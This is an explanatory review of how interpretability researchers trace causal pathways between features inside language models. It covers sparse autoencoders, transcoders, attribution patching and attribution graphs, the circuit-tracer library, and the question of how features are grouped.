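# Causal pathways between interpretable features in language models

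## Features and the tools that find them

A language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers ask which internal concepts caused which others to activate along the way, for instance whether "Dallas" activated a representation of Texas, which then led to "Austin".

Research on causal pathways between features is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Researchers usually start by breaking the model's internal activity into features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often match a recognisable concept. They then trace how features earlier in the computation (upstream) influence later ones (downstream). If the features are badly chosen, the connections between them explain very little, however carefully researchers measure them.

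### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's layers then change the list at each token position by adding to its numbers, so its length stays the same. Researchers call this list the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position and passes through 32 layers.

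Each layer has an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the mixture to the stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream at that position by a learned matrix to get a value for each of its neurons, then applies a nonlinear function to each value (ReLU, a common choice, turns negative values into zero). A second matrix converts the results into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream.

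Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole layer in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream after attention, and $h_{\ell}$ is the stream leaving the layer. Each component only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. It therefore works as a shared channel, and an MLP in layer 20 can take as input what an MLP in layer 3 added, even if no component in between used it.

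After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model takes its prediction from the last position, which is the only one with access to the whole prompt because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Any information from "Dallas" that contributes to the prediction "Austin" must therefore move through attention to the last position, as well as up through the layers.

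### Why single neurons are hard to read

The idea of circuits made of features came from work on vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom.

That neuron was a convenient unit, but the same network also contained one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make influence especially hard to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection amounts to 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

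The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept more than two by giving them directions that were not all at right angles. One active feature then looks like faint activity in others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. But rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter out the faint activity. A purely linear version of the network never used superposition. A space with thousands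 of dimensions has far more room for superposition, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less certain that superposition is why neurons in large language models are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, and cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, come closer to testing the hypothesis on natural language. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. This produced neurons with readable meanings, such as one that responds to planning verbs and another that responds to loud noises. Then they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024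 neurons to copy one of those layers. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with a typical neuron in the copy, and one neuron in the copy mixed body-part words with expressions of time. Compressing a layer of interpretable neurons can evidently produce polysemantic ones. But the experimenters imposed this compression, so the result doesn't show how much of the mixing in a large commercial model has the same origin.

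### What the three tools learn

If a concept corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, somebody has to find the direction. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for this. It takes the model's activity at one place, say the residual stream after layer 10, and learns to rewrite it as a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large stock. An encoder turns the activity $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature activations, where each activation says how strongly one feature is present at one token position. A decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

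$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

A transcoder is almost identical to a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as a wide MLP with few active neurons that stands in for the original narrow one. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature becomes on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that activation and adds to its output. In the first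 layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, they found a feature that roughly detects Polish surnames. Its encoder vector responds most strongly to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does this for all the MLPs of a model at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built CLTs at the AI company Anthropic, and the design comes down to two equations. The encoder computes the feature activations at layer $\ell$:

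$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix for that layer, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the resulting list of activations, one per feature. JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$:

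$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Training fits the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ to the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$. The index $\ell'$ runs over every layer from the first up to and including $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell'$, and the decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ maps the features of layer $\ell'$ to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature thus takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

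The sum over layers is meant to simplify circuits. A single CLT feature can capture an effect that the original MLPs build up over several layers, where a set of ordinary transcoders would need a feature in each layer. However, this requires a large dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. When the largest CLT for the 18-layer model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts and changed on the rest. This is a remarkable level of agreement for a replacement made of interpretable features.

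Ordinary per-layer transcoders require less compute and are still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) both use them to find circuits. The transcoders in the second paper have 163,840 features each.

### Why a transcoder suits the study of connections

Suppose one SAE describes the activity just before an MLP and another describes it just after. On the Dallas prompt, the first might contain an active feature for Dallas and the second an active feature for Texas. Both descriptions could be accurate without showing how the Dallas feature affects the Texas feature, because that step happens inside the MLP, across thousands of neurons that each apply a nonlinear function. The size of the effect therefore depends on what else is active at that position. Researchers can measure the effect on one input, but Dunefsky and colleagues argue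 that such measurements don't describe how the MLP behaves in general.

A transcoder reproduces the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only re-expresses the model's activations at one point. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the connection it provides between an upstream and a downstream feature depends on the transcoder's weights, which are fixed after training. Only the upstream feature's activation varies from prompt to prompt.

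There is some evidence that the transcoder's training target also yields better features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on a sparse model whose neurons provide known correct features to compare against. They trained an SAE and a transcoder with the same number of features on the same layer, and measured how well each recovered the vectors that the layer's neurons add to the residual stream. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The test favoured the SAE, because every output of that layer is exactly a sum of eight such vectors, which is the structure SAEs are designed for. The gap persisted under other ways of enforcing sparsity. However, the result comes from one layer of a very small model trained only on children's stories.

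In larger models, researchers usually compare tools by how closely each reproduces its target with a given number of active features, and the published results conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind test, they also judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma models, which reported that transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. There can still be a case for using transcoders in circuit work, because they replace the MLP with readable weights, but that case weakens the more of the MLP's output they fail to reproduce.

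*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a transcoder can predict the original network's output well while using a different mechanism. A connection between two transcoder features is therefore a hypothesis about the original network.

### Active together, predictive, causal

Calling two features "connected" can mean different things. The weakest meaning is that they are active together. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would correlate strongly across photographs because dogs have fur, even if neither detector received input from the other.

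A feature predicts a later one if its activation gives information about whether the later one will activate. It can do this without influencing the later feature. In children's stories, a feature for "once upon a time" in the first line would be a good predictor of a feature for the moral in the last. (Korznikov and colleagues found a neuron that responds to the moral lesson at the end of a story.) The moral feature might depend entirely on the few sentences just before it, and the opening feature could still predict it very well, because people tend to write stories that have both.

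One feature causes another if the second would have been different had the first been different. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to a feature's activation while the model runs, supports that claim directly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes how to intervene with a transcoder. The researcher changes one entry in the list of activations, calculates how this alters the transcoder's output, adds that difference to the real MLP's output and lets the rest of the model run. The prompt and all earlier computation stay the same, so any change downstream comes from the edit.

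Korznikov and colleagues changed the value of a neuron that encodes hunger in their sparse model. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model normally gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When they set the neuron to minus five times its value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, and those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This experiment measured the neuron's effect on the model's output. To test a connection between two features, researchers make the same kind of change to the upstream feature and record the activation of the downstream one.

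Even a successful intervention does not show that a feature has the same effect on other inputs, or that it is the model's only representation of a concept. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on one input which shows that a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and on other inputs the Polish-surname feature might be active without affecting it. Barez and colleagues discuss the possibility of multiple representations in the case of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal in places that nobody has yet identified.

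## How the influence of one feature on another is measured

The simplest way to measure an influence is ablation, in which researchers hold the upstream feature at zero and compare downstream activations with those from an ordinary run on the same prompt. If ablating a Dallas feature lowers the activation of a Texas feature from 5 to 1, the Dallas feature's effect on the Texas feature for that prompt was 4.

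That figure combines the effects of every route between the two features. Some of the drop may have come through a third feature, perhaps one for southern American cities, that the Dallas feature also activates. To isolate the direct effect, researchers have to keep everything in between at its original value while they change the upstream feature.

Ablation is simple, but a model has too many active features for researchers to test them all this way. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that ablating $n$ active features one at a time takes about $n$ runs of the model, which requires a lot of computation even for small models. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. The averages they report add up to about 1,860 active features at each token position, so a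 six-token phrase such as "The girls that the teacher sees" would need about 11,000 runs.

Measuring how much the output depends on each connection between features takes far more runs than measuring how much it depends on each feature. Every pair of features needs a separate run, in which the change to the upstream feature reaches one downstream feature and no other. A single phrase with 11,000 active features has tens of millions of pairs.

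### Estimating effects with gradients

Marks and colleagues avoided most of these runs by estimating the effects. Theirs was the first full method for SAE features, in the sense that it produced a whole graph of features with weighted connections at a manageable cost. They put an SAE on the output of every attention module and MLP, on the residual stream after every layer, and on the embeddings. Each SAE splits the activity $\mathbf{x}$ at its location into features and a remainder:

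$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the error term, the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the features fail to reconstruct. The right-hand side equals $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, so researchers can substitute it into the model without changing the output. They can then treat every feature activation and every error term as a step in the model's computation. In the Pythia SAEs, the errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Dropping them would have slightly degraded the model being studied, so Marks and colleagues kept them as nodes in the graph. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their effects can still be measured.

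The method usually starts from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that summarises the output. For this pair, $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of a feature $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model processes the first prompt (the clean one) but the feature takes the value it has on the second (the patch one):

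$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The $do$ notation stands for an intervention. If the intervention moves the model towards "are", the feature helps to carry the information that the subject is plural. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR, follow the statistical literature in calling this the indirect effect, because the change in the prompt affects the output through the feature. (In an attribution graph, an indirect effect runs from one feature to another through a third.) When there is no natural second prompt to supply a value for the feature, they set it to zero.

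Computing this exactly would bring back the problem of one run per feature. Attribution patching replaces it with an estimate based on the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the feature's activation changes slightly:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If the gradient is 0.2 and the activation would rise by 3, the estimated effect is their product, 0.6. One backward pass, which training also uses to compute how each number in a network affects the result, gives the gradients for all features at once. Researchers therefore need two ordinary runs and one backward pass to score every feature in the model.

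The estimate assumes that $m$ changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the patch value. For example, a feature might have no effect until its activation exceeds 2, after which each further unit adds 1 to $m$. If its activation is 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the patch prompt, the true effect is 1. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching would give an estimate of zero.

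Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$ evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 0.9. In the imaginary case, the ten points run from 3 down to 0.3, and four of them lie above 2. The average gradient is 0.4 and the estimated effect is 1.2, which is close to the true value. This method takes more computation, and the extra amount grows with $N$ and with the number of sequential steps in the model.

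Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact interventions on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms but, as in the imaginary case, it underestimated the effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for their main experiments.

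### From features to connections

These scores describe how much each feature matters to the output. To find out which features work through which others, Marks and colleagues score edges as well. For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$, the estimate has three factors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

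The first factor is the rate at which the output metric responds to the downstream feature $d$, the second is the rate at which $d$ responds to the upstream feature $u$, and the last is the change in $u$ between the two prompts. If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 2, the edge's score is their product, 0.3. The score is in units of the output metric, so an edge can be weak even when $u$ strongly drives $d$, if $d$ has little effect on the output.

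A feature in the residual stream leaving layer 3 can affect a feature in the stream leaving layer 4 directly, because layer 4 only adds to the stream, or through layer 4's attention module and MLP. The routes through these modules have edges of their own, so Marks and colleagues subtract their influence from the stream-to-stream edge to avoid counting it twice.

The error terms also complicate the gradients. An error is the original activity minus the SAE's reconstruction. If the gradient calculation lets the error vary with the features, any increase in a feature produces an equal and opposite change in the error, so every feature appears to have no effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they compute a feature's gradient. They then keep only the nodes and edges whose scores reach a chosen threshold, and these form the circuit.

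### What the SAE circuits explained

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The prompts covered four sentence structures, some simple ("The parents") and others with a second noun between the subject and the verb ("The secretaries near the cars").

To see how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, they replaced every node outside it with that node's average value over the dataset, and calculated

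$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric with every node averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. About 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 were enough for Gemma. Circuits made of ordinary neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 to explain half.

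The comparison makes the feature circuits look somewhat better than they are, because their nodes include error terms, and one error term is a whole vector that can carry much more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance collapsed, so the circuits depend partly on activity that nobody has interpreted. They also tested only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuit.

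Circuits had to be smaller to be read feature by feature. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", where the verb has to agree with "girls" and not with the nearer "teacher", the circuits chosen had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both contained features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others that promote the matching verb form. A second pathway used features that mark the boundaries of the clause "that the teacher sees", and moved information about the subject to the end of the clause. Gemma also had features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is plural. This is a convincing account of how a model could solve the problem, but each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that most of the performance came from parts of the model outside the circuit.

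The features were fairly easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers to rate their interpretability from 0 to 100, and the features in the Pythia agreement circuit averaged 62.3, against 30.2 for neurons that the same procedure selected. The volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

A circuit can also show that one behaviour has several causes. Marks and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M, and computed a circuit for each. In one cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit for this cluster contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly ("They were excited to") and another for objects that come just before "to" ("They asked us to").

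Marks and colleagues then tried to repair a classifier using its circuit, in an experiment called SHIFT. They trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the Pythia classifier got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. The researchers computed its circuit, examined each of the 67 features, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that respond to words associated with women. Setting these 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 per cent and lowered the match with gender to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. Removing randomly chosen features changed almost nothing. Retraining the classifier on the same skewed data with the 55 features still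 removed raised accuracy to 93.1 per cent, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, removing the features judged irrelevant raised accuracy from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent, and retraining raised it to 95.0 per cent.

SHIFT is good evidence that the method finds features that matter and that people can interpret many of them correctly. It is weaker evidence about the connections between features. SHIFT removes features, and the faithfulness test keeps some features and replaces the others with their average values, so neither experiment tests whether an individual edge is right.

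### Building an attribution graph

Marks and colleagues have to estimate a feature's effect with gradients because the effect passes through the model's nonlinear parts: the MLPs, attention and normalisation. Researchers can calculate a direct effect exactly if they replace the MLPs with transcoders.

Dunefsky and colleagues worked out the basic case. Take two transcoder features at the same token position, with the source in an earlier layer than the target. The contribution of the source to the target is

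$$a_s\,(\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The dot product is larger the more closely the two vectors line up. It is a fixed number, which researchers call a virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues also calculated contributions that pass through an attention head from one position to another.

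Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to cross-layer transcoders. They first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they build a local replacement model for that prompt alone:

1. They replace the output of each MLP with the CLT's reconstruction of it.
2. The reconstruction is never perfect, so at every layer and position they add back the difference between the real output and the reconstructed one, as a constant.
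3. They freeze the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, at the values from the original run. Attention then moves information between positions in fixed proportions.
4. They freeze normalisation in the same way. The model regularly rescales the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size, and they hold that divisor at its recorded value.

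On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original because the added constants guarantee it. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point but can drift away from it elsewhere.

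The features' thresholds are now the only nonlinear step. Everything before a feature's threshold is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

The attribution graph has a node for every active feature at every position, every token embedding, every error and every candidate output token. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge is

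$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T}\, J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

This is the same "activation times weight" as before, with a longer expression for the weight. $W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector that the source feature adds to the MLP output at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation. $W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector. $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which the stream at the target's position changes with the stream at the source's position. The expression sums over layers because a CLT feature writes to several of them, and everything it writes before layer $\ell_t$ can reach the target.

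One can think of $J$ as the sum of all routes through the frozen model that avoid the MLPs. At each layer, information either stays in place in the residual stream or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies it by a frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. If the two features are at the same position and no attention is involved, the formula reduces to a dot product between the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector.

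### Adding up the edges

A feature's pre-activation is its value before it meets the threshold. Because the local replacement model is linear up to that point, the pre-activation $h_t$ of a target is just the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose the target feature promotes the word "Austin", has a threshold of 2.0, and has only three sources. The numbers are invented.

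| Source feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texas | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Capital cities | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Pre-activation | | | 2.6 |

The total of 2.6 is above the threshold, so the feature has an activation of 2.6. If the total had been 1.9, the activation would have been zero.

The contributions explain the total exactly, but they don't always predict what an ablation would do. Without the capital-cities feature, the total falls to 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off completely. Its activation drops by 2.6, more than twice the value of the edge.

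An edge measures only the direct effect of one feature on another. The Dallas feature's edge is negative, so removing the feature would raise the total to 3.2 if nothing else changed. But the Dallas feature probably helped to activate the Texas feature, and without Texas the target would have very little input left. Measuring influence that runs through other features requires following several edges in a row.

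Researchers calculate the edges into a target by running one backward pass from its encoder vector. This gives the contributions of all its sources at once, so the computation needed for the whole graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, even though the number of edges grows much faster. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and calculate incoming edges only for the features that seem to influence the output most.

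### How the two approaches compare

Hanna and colleagues say that transcoder circuits have more accurate edges than SAE circuits, which is correct for direct effects. But an attribution graph gives exact values only for the local replacement model, which may respond to changes differently from the original model. The SAE method approximates values for the original model itself, since inserting the SAE features and errors does not change its computation.

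To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph, one at a time, for 20 prompts and measured the change in downstream features. They compared these changes with the influence predicted from the graph, including influence through intermediate features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order. This is reasonably strong, but they also froze the attention patterns during the ablations, which makes agreement more likely.

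The two methods also use different baselines. In the SAE method with paired prompts, a feature scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts. A feature that signals "a verb comes next" is probably about equally active after "The girl" and "The girls", so it would score close to zero, even though the model may depend on it to produce a verb at all. An attribution graph compares each source with zero, so the same feature could have large edges. Paired prompts therefore suit a narrow question, such as why the model produced "have" rather than "has". An attribution graph includes more of what went into the prediction, much of which may be general processing involved in producing a sentence.

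Both approaches first need sparse dictionaries for the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million features. After training, the main computation for each new prompt is the backward passes. The SAE method needs less computation to score features, because attribution patching takes three passes in total, but it also has to work backwards from individual features when it scores edges.

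SAE edges don't show what happens inside the MLPs. Attribution graphs make that step readable, but they don't explain how attention patterns form because they hold those patterns fixed. If a feature matters mainly because it makes the model attend to the right word, the graph may show it as unimportant. The SAE method approximately captures such effects because its gradients pass through the attention patterns instead of treating them as fixed.

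Both methods also have errors that no feature explains. In an attribution graph, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards stops there. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may be missing important mechanisms when much of its influence starts from error nodes.

### Pruning, and software for making graphs

A complete attribution graph is too big to read, because roughly a hundred features are active at each position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from one feature, keeping only its largest contributors, then the largest contributors of those, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues instead pruned the graph as a whole. They scored each node by its total influence on the output, over routes of any length, and kept the highest-scoring nodes that together accounted for about 80 per cent of that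 influence. They then did the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, keeping enough to account for about 98 per cent of the influence.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, while the behaviour explained falls by only about 20 per cent. That figure measures influence within the graph, not how many more answers the model would get wrong without the missing nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe the cut-offs as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graphs readable. A missing edge in a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that two features are unconnected, because the connection may have fallen just below the cut-off.

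Circuit-tracer is an open-source library that builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs. When Hanna and colleagues began work on it, Anthropic had not released code for the whole procedure. The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. To save memory, it keeps most of the transcoder weights on disk and loads them only when they are used. It also lets researchers change the activations of chosen features and see the effect on the output. People who don't write code can make graphs for two smaller models on the website Neuronpedia.

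The library normally traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to make up 95 per cent of the probability. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trace graphs back from a linear probe, a direction trained to detect a concept such as toxicity in the model's activity.

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library on Gemma 2 2B by asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and a graph for the same question about Oakland contained California features. They then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features multiplied by −4 and the California features set to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which had a probability of 0.30. This supports the reading of the graph,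 although such large changes push the features well outside their normal range.

The library calculates the edges of a graph like this automatically, but a researcher still has to look through the features, decide what each one responds to, and choose which ones to group together as "Texas".

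## What makes a set of features one group

Researchers group features because several of them often do the same job on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to different capitalisations and contexts of that word. On this prompt, it matters only that "Digital" starts with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same downstream nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as a single unit, called a supernode.

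Groups are also needed because the tools can split one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general feature for saying "during" would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. Larger CLTs had narrower features. This is feature splitting, in which a tool learns many specific features instead of one broad one. It can lead to feature absorption, where specific features take over cases that a general feature should cover. For example, a general feature for US cities might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles.

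A group can recombine these fragments, but only for one prompt, because its members are nodes in that prompt's attribution graph. Another prompt may activate different fragments of the same concept, which makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is at work on both.

### Ways of judging similarity

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features sometimes by the text they are active on, sometimes by the output tokens they promote, and sometimes by their incoming or outgoing edges. Another option is to group features that are repeatedly active together. None of these criteria is enough on its own to define a group.

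Of the ways to group features, the text that activates them is the easiest to check, but it can be misleading. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues mistakenly thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the example texts. Grouping by text would have put this feature, which represents the inputs, with features that represent the result.

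Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem with the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three active features all looked as if they might stand for blue, but suppressing only one of them changed the answer, from "blue" to "red". Its downstream connections were to features for naming the colour blue. One of the others was connected to features for the red, green and blue values that computers use to encode colours, and the third seemed to be a general colour feature. (Two "green" features that look alike also turned out to have different downstream connections.)

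The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five lookalike features. In each set, only one feature changed the answer when it was suppressed, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The score was 0.457 with example texts alone, 0.446 with example texts and promoted tokens, 0.381 with example texts and downstream features, and 0.355 with all three. The standard descriptions, example texts and promoted tokens, were hardly better than guessing, though ten sets is a small sample and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

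The tokens a feature promotes are more useful for identifying its role in late layers, where it may directly raise the score of "Austin". Earlier features affect the output mostly through other features, so the tokens they directly promote are weak evidence of their role.

Grouping features by what activates them can also conflict with grouping them by their effects on the output. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) often found neurons that depended on the same parts of a prompt but pushed the output in opposite directions. If a group is supposed to be a cause, its members should be grouped by their effects. Suppressing a group with opposing effects would remove both support for an answer and opposition to it, so the answer might hardly change even if every member mattered.

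Having similar edges is the criterion closest to what researchers mean when they say that features play the same role. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities. They also included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan", because it shared a property that mattered on this prompt. Its activating text alone would not have suggested including it. But edges depend on the prompt, and clustering features by their edges or by their decoder vectors did not produce all the groups that Ameisen and colleagues needed.

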